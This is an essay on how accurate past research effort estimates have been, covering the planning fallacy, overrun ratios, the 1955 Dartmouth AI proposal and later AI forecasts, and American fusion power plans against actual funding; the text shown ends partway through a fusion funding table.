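# The track record of research effort estimates, from the Dartmouth summer project to early Friendly AI plans

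## What a research effort estimate is and how to score one

A research effort estimate is a statement of the people, money or time that research will need to reach a stated goal. Scientists put such estimates into grant proposals, and governments use them to set budgets. Several famous ones come from artificial intelligence. The organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College made one in 1955. Around 2000, independent builders who promised general AI (AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do) made others, as did the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that planned to create "Friendly AI", its name for a powerful AI that would be and stay benevolent. Fusion power, the American War on Cancer and self-driving cars also have long records of such estimates.

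Similar estimates now exist for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are very capable. Governments, companies and donors want these estimates so they can decide how many researchers to pay and how soon to start, and judge whether the work can finish before AI systems become capable enough for a failure to be dangerous. Nobody can yet check the estimates against the outcome, so how accurate older estimates were is some of the best available evidence on how far to trust them.

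### Years, people and money

An estimate can be of calendar time, labour, money or team size. Labour is usually measured in person-years, each being one person working for one year. Ten person-years of work won't necessarily take ten people one year or one person ten years, because the size of a team can change how much labour a task needs. *The team scaling fallacy* (Staats, Milkman and Fox, 2012) reports an experiment in which teams of two and teams of four built a Lego model. According to *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on how people judge the time that work will take, the pairs needed an average of 36 minutes of labour, summed across members, and the teams of four needed 53. If all the builders worked throughout, a pair took 18 minutes by the clock and a team of four took about 13. Doubling the team therefore raised the labour, and would have raised the cost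 of wages paid by the minute, by 47%, while cutting the clock time by about a quarter rather than by half. The builders had allowed for some extra labour in the larger teams, but not enough. Outside judges expected the larger teams to need less total labour than the pairs.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task and never need to talk to each other, as in reaping wheat. Otherwise someone has to train each newcomer, and each pair of workers may have to coordinate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three people, 10 for five and 45 for ten.

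Brooks gives the example of a 12-person-month job that a manager assigns to three people for four months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one. If the manager misjudged only that quarter, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people, making five. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers, which leaves only two people doing the planned work. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month left, and redividing the job has taken extra time, so the project is as late as if nobody had joined.

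Larger research groups also need more administrators per researcher. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a formula for academic organisations in which the number of administrative staff grows with the number of academics raised to the power 1.3, so ten times as many academics need about twenty times as many administrators.

Scoring an estimate means comparing years with years and money with money. If a group says that six people could solve a problem in ten years, but it only ever gets two people, its failure to finish in ten years is little evidence against the estimate. The estimate also doesn't imply that two people should finish in thirty years.

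### Forecasts, targets, conditions and pitches

"Ten years" in a research plan can be any of four kinds of statement, and people often confuse them. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a miss would show |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: what the speaker expects | "We will probably finish in about ten years." | The speaker misjudged the work or had bad luck. |
| Target: what the speaker wants | "We must finish within ten years." | The group fell short of a goal, which it may never have expected to reach. |
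| Conditional estimate: what the speaker expects if something else happens | "With $50 million a year, we would finish in ten years." | Very little, unless the money came. |
| Funding pitch: a statement meant to win money or approval | "Fund us and you will have results in ten years." | Possibly only that the speaker wanted the money. |

Executives who ask software managers for an estimate often want a commitment or a plan to meet a target instead. McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* defines a commitment as a promise to deliver software with specified functions and quality by a specified date. Brooks compares software managers to a cook with an impatient customer. The customer's hurry can determine when the cook promises the omelette, but it doesn't change how long the eggs take to set.

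Conditions cause trouble because so many go unstated. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noted that experts who forecast a firm's revenue usually assume normal times and leave out war or depression. If either comes, the experts feel that their forecast no longer applies. Kahneman and Tversky counted this habit among the causes of overconfidence. A fair scorer can excuse a miss if the forecaster named the condition beforehand and it then failed, but a condition the forecaster discovers only after the miss deserves much less credit.

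Pitches tend to underestimate costs. When Norway was deciding whether to back the 1994 Winter Olympics, the county of Lillehammer estimated the cost at about €100 million, but the Games cost close to €1 billion. The county stood to receive most of the benefit while bearing little of the cost. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe this case without concluding that the planners lied. They think that deliberate lowballing certainly occurs but that nobody knows how often, partly because people can come to believe the figures that suit them. "Pitch" therefore refers to the occasion on which a statement was made, and a pitch can also be an honest forecast.

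Even a plain forecast is ambiguous. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers to estimate a programming task and then to explain what they had meant by the number. Of the developers, 37% meant the time with no unexpected problems, 27% the most likely time, 9% a safe figure, and 5% a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. The other 22% did not know. These meanings can give different numbers because there is a limit to how early a task can finish but not to how late. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a drive to work that most often lasts about 30 minutes. Traffic sometimes makes it far longer, so only about 30% of trips take 30 minutes or less, and a driver who wants to be 90% sure of arriving on time must allow 55. A driver who honestly gives the most likely time will be late on most days, so one overrun is weak evidence that the forecaster made a mistake.

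### The overrun ratio

The simplest score is the overrun ratio:

overrun ratio = actual time or cost ÷ estimated time or cost

A project that takes exactly as long as planned has a ratio of 1, and one that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a relative measure of this sort for comparing unlike projects, because the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere, even though the raw costs of two different technologies may be unrelated.

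Dictionaries make good worked examples because they are large scholarly projects with a clear end. In 1879 the Philological Society of London agreed with Oxford University Press and the editor James Murray on a new English dictionary of four volumes, to take about ten years. After five years, according to the Oxford English Dictionary's *History of the OED*, Murray and his colleagues had reached the word "ant". The last volume appeared in April 1928, 49 years after the agreement, so the ratio is 49 ÷ 10 = 4.9. That is the correct score for the estimate, but it overstates how slowly the editors worked, because the finished dictionary had ten volumes instead of four. They took nearly five years per volume, about twice the planned two and a half, though the comparison is rough because volumes differ in size.

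Another estimate for the same dictionary has a ratio of 1. In 1984 the Press set up a team to merge the old text with its supplements and publish the result in 1989. The team, which was working mostly with existing text, published on time.

For an unfinished project, the actual time is unknown, so the ratio is only a lower bound. The Thesaurus Linguae Latinae is a Latin dictionary, made in Munich, that aims to show every way each word was used up to about AD 600. *The Ultimate Latin Dictionary* (NPR Illinois, 2016) dates its start to 1894. The first estimate was 15 years, but after 15 years the editors had reached only the first half of the letter D, according to the project's own history. By the end of 2026 the work had run for 132 years, so the ratio is at least 132 ÷ 15 = 8.8. A more lenient count uses 20 years, because The Independent gives the first estimate as 15 or 20 years, and starts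 in 1899, when the editors began writing articles. That ratio is still above 6. The editors now expect to finish around 2050, which would raise the 8.8 to 10.4, but that date is a new forecast and should not be used in the score.

Wars and political upheaval stopped the work several times, an example of the unspoken conditions that Kahneman and Tversky describe. These interruptions cannot explain the slow progress of the first fifteen years, which were mostly peaceful. The scholars had to develop methods for compiling and classifying the material as they went, and they kept wanting to include new research (Thesaurus Linguae Latinae, 2025). In most research, too, people discover part of what the work involves only by doing it.

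A lower bound is informative only once it passes 1. A project estimated to take ten years has a lower bound of 0.3 in its third year, and it could still finish early, on time or late. Abandoned projects never get a final ratio, and a survey that leaves them out will make the track record look better than it is.

The choice of estimate matters as much as the choice of end date. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study of 31 large Norwegian road projects in which the average overrun was 0% against the budgets planners set just before construction, but 53% against the earlier figures parliament saw when it decided whether to build. For a research promise, the early figure is usually the one to score, because people relied on it when they decided to begin.

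### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in that same 1977 report, which they wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. It is the tendency to expect one's own task to go faster than similar past tasks, even when one knows how long those took. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking plays some part, but the error often persists even when people are penalized for it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) stress how odd it is that people believe their predictions are usually unrealistic but are still optimistic about the task in front of them. The size of the error varies a good deal with the kind and size of task.

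Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is based on a distinction between two ways of making an estimate, which Kahneman calls the inside view and the outside view in *Beware the 'inside view'*. A forecaster taking the inside view builds the estimate from the project's own details and steps, while one taking the outside view asks how long similar projects took. The past projects the forecaster chooses as similar are the reference class.

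The inside view goes wrong partly because small risks add up. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going smoothly. The chance that all twenty go smoothly is only 36%, but a planner who checks them one by one will find nothing to worry about. Planners who know this tend to add a margin for delays, but they start from their original estimate and adjust it too little. Close knowledge of a project makes the error worse because it makes the project seem unique. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) describe the same habit in decision makers generally, who treat each case as unique and neglect statistics on past cases.

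Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure starts with a reference class and its average outcome. The expert then makes an intuitive estimate for the particular case and judges how well such estimates usually predict results, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). The corrected estimate is

class average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class average)

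Say a team expects to finish in three years, similar projects took eight on average, and predictability is 0.4. The corrected estimate is 8 + 0.4 × (3 − 8) = 6 years. If predictability were zero, the corrected estimate would be eight years. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve practice but had not tested it systematically.

Much then depends on the reference class, and there is no rule for choosing it. A broad class supplies plenty of data, but its projects may have little in common with the one at hand, while a narrow class may hold only two or three projects. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions had hardly any reference class, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. Alignment looks like a problem of that type. For novel products, they suggest changing the question. There is no set of past alignment problems, but people have often estimated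 how long other hard research would take, and we can ask how far off they were.

### Reading the famous cases

A bare ratio hides most of what a reader needs in order to learn from such a case. Five questions bring it out:

1. What exactly did someone promise? The answer includes the goal as well as the number, since "a working demonstration" and "a product on sale" can lie decades apart.
2. Who made the promise, and who was listening?
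3. On what condition did it rest, and did the condition hold?
4. What happened, by what date and at what cost?
5. What explains the gap? The work may have been harder than it looked, the goal may have grown, the money may never have come, or the number may have been a pitch from the start.

The cases people remember are not a fair sample of research estimates, because some cases are more likely than others to be remembered or counted. This distortion is called a selection effect. People remember extreme overruns, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note, and soon forget projects that finished a little early.

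Selection also affects which projects begin. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen imagine ten painters bidding to paint a house. Some of their time estimates are too high and some too low, but they are right on average. An owner who favours low bids will tend to hire a painter who guessed too low, and will conclude that painters are optimists. Research funders who prefer quick, cheap proposals are in the same position. They would see real overruns even if researchers as a group had no bias.

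The famous cases are a poor guide to how often research estimates fail, or by how much. Large samples of ordinary projects are better for that, but the famous cases show in detail how particular estimates went wrong. Both kinds of evidence can help a forecaster today decide whether to raise an estimate or only widen it. Raising an estimate moves its middle value to a longer time or a larger effort, while widening it keeps the middle value and gives more probability to both much shorter and much longer times.

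## The 1955 Dartmouth proposal and the AI predictions that followed

The best-known research estimate in artificial intelligence comes from the Dartmouth summer project, and people often misremember it as a promise. Four scientists wrote the project's proposal in August 1955 and sent it to the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, had the idea and chose the name "artificial intelligence". Marvin Minsky of Harvard had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had founded information theory.

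### Two months and ten men

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, which is 20 person-months, or about 1.7 person-years. They listed seven topics: computers and how to program them, the use of language, networks of simulated neurons, a theory of how much computation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

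McCarthy and colleagues requested $13,500, roughly $160,000 in 2026 money. The request covered six salaries of $1,200, two of $700 for graduate students, and travel, rent and office costs, though the budget items add up to only $13,000. They expected Bell Laboratories and IBM to go on paying their own staff, so the labour would have cost more than the grant.

The organisers said they would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Their forecast was much more modest than these aims. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of them if well-chosen scientists worked on them together for a summer. They made this forecast in a request for funding.

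Their individual statements were even more cautious. Rochester wanted a machine that showed originality. He described two approaches that he thought would probably succeed eventually, but said it was unclear "how many years or generations it would take". Shannon planned to start with very simple environments and work up in stages, and warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months.

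The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that in 1956, the year of the workshop, many people predicted human-level machine intelligence within 20 years. The proposal contains no such figure. The best-known 20-year forecast came from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who had visited the workshop. He wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

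### Programs or machines

The organisers conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the greater difficulty was that people could not yet write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

The amount of memory and computation that AI later needed to work is strong evidence against this. The IBM 701 had a main memory of 73,728 bits. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they would fill the memories of about 38 million IBM 701s. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it. The IBM 704, the newer machine that Rochester was busy with in 1956, could do about 12,000 additions a second. At that rate, the training would have taken about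 800 billion years.

Researchers in 1955 also lacked the necessary programs. Nobody had a good method for training networks with many layers, and researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, only in 2017. Better methods also reduce the computation needed. OpenAI researchers estimated that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. That is a large reduction, but it is tiny compared with the difference in computing power between an IBM 704 and the computers that trained GPT-3. Perhaps a far more efficient program could have run on a 1955 computer, though nobody has found one in seventy years.

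The organisers had estimated the work in scientists' time. If it also depended on chips that the electronics industry would take decades to develop, doubling the team would have brought them hardly any closer to a machine that could use language.

### The summer of 1956

The foundation granted about half the money requested. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, told McCarthy that the field was still hard to grasp and suggested "a modest gamble". Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the rest from participants' notes, mainly those of Ray Solomonoff, who later developed a mathematical theory of prediction.

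In May 1956 McCarthy expected eleven people: six for the whole period, three for four weeks and two for two weeks. Over eight weeks, that would be 64 person-weeks, compared with 80 if ten people stayed throughout. The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for all of it. Solomonoff listed 20 people who came at some point, but many stayed for a day or less. Trenchard More, whom Rochester sent in his own place for three weeks, took attendance on ten weekdays in July and recorded an average of 4.4 people.

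The Dartmouth participants never settled on a joint project. On 7 August, ten days before the workshop ended, McCarthy was still asking the others whether they would work on chess. Minsky was strongly against it, Shannon doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence, and Rochester would go along if nothing better came up.

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short account from memory, McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work" and that people mostly continued with what they had been doing before. He recalled asking for $15,000 and getting $7,500, and did not think the group had spent all of it. He blamed the grant's arrival in December, when most people had already made firm summer plans. In a later interview quoted by Grace Solomonoff, he also complained that the foundation had given nowhere near enough money. If some of the grant was left over, its late arrival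 looks like the better explanation, although a larger grant might have persuaded people to stay longer.

Two groups at the workshop had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. Both projects had begun elsewhere. Newell and Simon had designed the Logic Theorist by the end of 1955. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) describes it in 65 pages and is dated 12 July 1956, in the workshop's fourth week.

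The workshop led to some later work. Minsky suggested a program that would use diagrams to guide proofs in geometry. Rochester took up the idea at IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy borrowed list processing, a way of storing and linking symbols, from Newell, Simon and Shaw, and began work on the programming language Lisp in autumn 1958. He still called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no worse than that of many conferences. He thought the workshop mattered mainly because it gave the field a name and a long-term goal. Ray Solomonoff's private list of his gains included an "idea of how poor most thought in this field is".

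The forecast was conditional on a selected group working together for a summer, which did not happen, so the outcome is little evidence of what such a group would have achieved. It does reflect on the organisers' planning, since they had assumed that ten busy scientists would be free for two months.

In a Dartmouth alumni magazine article for the workshop's seventieth anniversary, Hertog writes that the workshop "failed to deliver" and that research funding then dried up. The dates do not fit this account well. *The Dartmouth Conference* reports that McCarthy and Minsky met with enthusiasm when they proposed an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 1958. The serious funding cuts came in the 1970s, after many more predictions.

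### Whether the organisers should have known better

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also studied 95 dated AI predictions, analysed the proposal. They tried to judge it by what people knew in 1955, and found no great overconfidence in the full text. The organisers had broken the problem into parts, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and had simple models to start from. They also had about as much expertise as anyone could have had at the time.

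The three researchers think the organisers' confidence came from an unspoken outside view. The organisers had often built simple models of complicated problems and got useful results, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. Computers already did arithmetic that took people years of training, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, the organisers were using the wrong reference class.

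There were reasons for doubt even then. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The early successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems. And a computer with the memory of an IBM 701 could match a brain only if most of what the brain does was unnecessary. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that the organisers should have said which parts might turn out to be hard. More generally, they argue that people use words such as "concept" and "abstraction" easily, so they are tempted to think that a formal model with the same labels has captured what the words mean.

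That lesson seems right to me as a matter of how the field went wrong, but their final score is too harsh.

The proposal's predictions have been called "very wrong" on the grounds that all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers claimed. But the organisers set no date for completing any task and predicted only an advance on at least one.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In 1957, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon presented them on 14 November at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, in a lecture that both men had prepared and that they published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. They based the predictions on the speed of recent research. Their evidence included a program that played fair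 checkers, another that designed small electric motors, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, and the Logic Theorist. They warned that successful programs of the kind they had in mind were "still very few".

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. At the 1967 deadline, MIT's program Mac Hack was playing in amateur tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, 39.5 years after the prediction, for an overrun ratio of about 4. Deep Blue won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer could in 1957.

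They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. One candidate is the Robbins conjecture, about the axioms of Boolean algebra, which had been open since the 1930s. A program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved it on 10 October 1996 after running for eight days, according to a New York Times report quoted in the online post *breakthrough in AI*. Counting this proof gives a ratio of 3.9. But people had posed the conjecture, so the program didn't discover it, and the post placed it on the fringe of mathematics. A stricter judge might date the prediction's fulfilment to 2026, when AI systems were proving results of undoubted importance, which makes the ratio 6.9.

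The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. By 1997, David Cope's programs were writing pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own. If that fulfills the prediction, the ratio is again about 4, but critics disagreed about the music's worth, and there is no agreed test.

Finally, Simon and Newell expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Computer models are common in parts of psychology, but after 69 years most theories still take other forms, so the ratio is at least 6.9. The prediction depended as much on psychologists' choices as on what computers could do, so more AI research would not necessarily have made it come true.

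### From the Summer Vision Project to the Lighthill report

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a memo for the Summer Vision Project. He wanted to use the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". In July they were to write programs to pick out simple objects such as balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August they would go on to patterned objects, such as a cigarette packet, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

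Papert's schedule was a work plan for students, and he may have chosen the project partly because it divided neatly into separate jobs. The schedule did badly as a forecast. By the end of 1970, MIT had a robot that could look at a structure of toy blocks and build a copy, but naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs took much longer. The usual landmark is 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories by a wide margin. That was 46 years after Papert's plan, or about 280 times the two months he had scheduled, though the contest was harder than the scenes he had in mind.

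Minsky allowed more time, writing in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, he was predicting 1997. By late 2026, 59 years had passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 2 even if the problem is now substantially solved. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later said he had been misquoted, so that figure deserves little weight.

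These ratios differ partly because of how they are calculated. When two people predict the same event and it comes late, the one who allowed less time gets the higher ratio. Minsky's ratio of 2 and Papert's ratio of 280 therefore do not show that Minsky understood the problem 140 times better.

In 1973, the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a survey of AI requested by Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic science. He concluded that no part of the field had yet made discoveries with the major impact that researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets bigger. If each step offers 30 choices, four steps give 810,000 sequences and eight steps give about 656 billion. Methods that worked on toy problems could therefore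 fail completely on real ones.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this difficulty from the beginning, and the record supports him. The Dartmouth proposal mentions the inefficiency of trying every answer. Grace Solomonoff reports from the participants' notes that in July 1956 the workshop discussed how the solving time of one adaptive machine rose exponentially with its size. But the later forecasts are harder to excuse because researchers knew about the obstacle and still expected to get past it within a decade or so.

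After the report, the British government cut its support for AI research to a few universities. American funding also shrank in the 1970s, partly because Congress had required since 1969 that research funded by the Defense Department have a direct military purpose. This requirement hurt much civilian work, whether or not it had produced the promised results.

### The four aims in late 2026

Machines can now use language. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, can hold conversations, translate and write on request. November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is a reasonable date for when this became clear to the public.

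They can also solve many kinds of problems once reserved for humans, including hard ones in programming, science and mathematics. Abstraction is harder to score because the organisers gave no test for it. Current models learn concepts from examples and apply them to new problems, which would probably have satisfied the organisers. Researchers still argue about how closely these concepts resemble human ones.

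The route mostly differed from the one the organisers had in mind. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In some later projects, such as Cyc, researchers tried to write down common sense by hand. Language model developers instead describe a training procedure, and the model learns grammar and concepts that nobody has fully written down. Neural networks were on the organisers' list of topics, but Minsky gave up his work on them around the time of the workshop.

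Whether machines have achieved self-improvement depends most on how it is defined. *A brief history of AI* (2021) notes that Samuel's checkers program already improved with practice and came to play better than Samuel did. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found a way to shorten the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI systems now do much of the programming that goes into their successors. No machine yet improves itself without human help, since people still decide what to build and provide the computers.

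The overrun ratio for Dartmouth therefore depends on what one takes the organisers to have promised for their two months:

| Reading of the proposal | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A significant advance, if a selected group works together all summer | The group never formed | None, because the condition failed |
| A significant advance by anyone by the end of the summer | The Logic Theorist, which began elsewhere | About 1 |
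| A significant advance that grew out of the workshop | Gelernter's geometry prover, 1959 | About 18 |
| A machine that can use language | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 400 |
| All four aims in full | Unfinished in December 2026 | At least 420 |

Only the first row matches what the organisers wrote. The ratios of 400 and above come from the popular story, in which the organisers promised the machines in two months. They are so large mainly because two months is so short. If the organisers had promised the same machines in ten years, the same dates would give ratios of about 7.

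## Fusion power: planned dates, funding and results

Fusion researchers have forecast working power plants since the 1950s, but no fusion plant had supplied electricity to a grid by late 2026. Their estimates are unusually easy to examine because American officials estimated in 1976 how much money each date would require, and Congress's later spending is on public record.

A fusion reactor releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, and it has to keep doing so cheaply enough to sell electricity. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so they merge only when they collide at high speed. This requires a temperature about ten times that of the Sun's core, according to the National Academies. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and touching a solid wall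 would cool it. Most researchers hold the plasma with magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use inertial confinement, in which lasers compress a tiny fuel pellet so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. With either method, most of the energy leaves as fast neutrons, and a power plant would have to capture that energy as heat to drive a turbine.

Researchers measure progress by the gain, written Q:

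Q = fusion power produced ÷ heating power put into the plasma

At Q = 1, called scientific breakeven, the plasma produces as much fusion power as the heaters deliver to it. A power plant needs far more. Suppose the heaters draw 125 megawatts of electricity to put 50 megawatts into the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of all heat into electricity. At Q = 1, the plant produces 100 megawatts of heat and 40 megawatts of electricity, far less than the heaters draw. At Q = 10, it produces 550 megawatts of heat and 220 megawatts of electricity. Powering the heaters leaves 95 megawatts, and the magnets, pumps and cooling systems need some of that. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for American legislators, says that an operating reactor will need a Q above 10.

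### Seventy years of forecasts

In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted fusion electricity within a couple of decades. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a reporter asked him a couple of years later how long it would take, and he answered "twenty minus two". Some of his American colleagues were more optimistic. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, cites predictions from the 1950s that a demonstration reactor would run within ten years. Plasma then leaked out of every magnetic container that researchers tried, and they were pessimistic for most of the 1960s.

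Optimism about fusion grew at the end of the 1960s, when Soviet physicists reported much better results from tokamaks. David Rose of MIT was already hopeful in February 1968. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints Rose's forecast that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that.

Later dates came from governments and their advisers. In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as a target, rather than a forecast, for a demonstration plant. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a programme that could have a demonstration plant running by 2025. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that in 1995 a presidential review panel still found 2025 reasonable, with commercial plants by about 2040, if the programme received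 the necessary money.

| Year | Source of the date | Goal | Years allowed | Years elapsed by late 2026 ÷ years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Fusion electricity in about 20 years | 20 | 3.6 |
| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid, 1993 to 2003 | 25 to 35 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| 1976 | US plan, "aggressive" funding | Demonstration plant, 1998 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | Act of Congress | Demonstration plant, 2000 | 20 | 2.3 |
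| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee | Demonstration plant, 2025 | 35 | 1.0 |

The last column gives a lower bound on the overrun ratio for Bhabha and Rose. The other three were conditional on Congress providing the money, which it did not do, so their values are lower bounds only if one ignores that condition.

### Is it always thirty years away?

An old joke holds that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, Popik traces that wording to a physicist quoted in BusinessWeek in 1990, though the idea was in print by 1986. The joke fits the dates above fairly well, since forecasters from 1955 to 1990 predicted that fusion was 20 to 35 years away.

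Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on 45 texts published from 1986 to 2022. They fitted curves to the number of years each text gave and concluded that the joke is wrong. They put a first plant about 19 years away in the early 1990s, 28 years away in both the early 2000s and early 2010s, and about 18 years away when the paper appeared.

Takeda and colleagues' evidence does not fully support that conclusion. At least ten of the 45 texts only repeat the joke, but they counted these as the writers' own expectations. Their straight-line trends are not statistically significant, and only the more flexible curves are. Even if the straight lines are right, the expected dates kept moving back. If forecasts are sound, the time remaining should shrink by ten years per decade. The fitted lines fall by only 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration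 plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, so the expected dates moved back by 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade.

Peter Turchi, a physicist with sixty years in the field, offered a harsher version in *Fusion power's future* (2022). He recalls that the reactor was ten years away when the research was ten years old, twenty years away when it was twenty, and so on. That fits the first four decades fairly well, but not the later ones. In 2018, when the American programme was 67 years old, optimists were giving 2040 as the date, which was 22 years away.

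### The 1976 plan

The best-known fusion estimate is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran American fusion research after the 1973 oil crisis. The plan describes five levels of effort, called Logics, and gives a schedule for each rather than a single date.

| Path | How the work would proceed | Demonstration plant | Total from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Average per year |
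|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary fixed level | Perhaps never | No total | No total |
| Logic II | New projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III | Projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled in parallel | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met at once | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

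A 1978 dollar bought about as much as five dollars in 2026, so Logic III would cost nearly $80 billion today.

The totals for Logics II, III and IV are similar. A slower programme spends less each year but has to pay its laboratories for more years, so the planners calculated that delay would cost slightly more overall. Only Logic V, the crash programme, would have cost much more, because it called for building more machines in parallel without waiting for results from earlier ones.

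The claim that the government knowingly chose never to have fusion comes from Logic I. A redrawn version of the plan's funding chart, popular online, labels Logic I, the lowest line, "fusion never". The planners wrote only that a practical system "might never be built" if research continued at that pace.

The dates also depended on the physics. Logic III assumed that progress would be good enough to justify each new machine, and 1998 was only its reference date for a tokamak plant. That date could move up to 1995 with better results or slip to 2005 with worse ones. ERDA also warned against following the plan blindly. The plan stated the conditions for its estimates in advance, which most forecasters do not do.

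The planners were nevertheless extrapolating a long way. Tokamaks in 1976 typically reached ion temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 keV, a unit of plasma temperature, and a reactor needed about 10 keV. The planners listed 21 areas where a plant would need proven solutions, from plasma physics to maintenance and economics. Three years later GAO objected that parts of the work were still basic research, so it was too early to assume that anyone had identified all the problems.

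### What Congress paid

Rowberg lists the money Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion each year, in 2000 dollars. Dividing by 2.44 converts these amounts to 1978 dollars, which the plan uses. All amounts below are in millions.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1979 | 291 | 430 | 322 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
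| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 |

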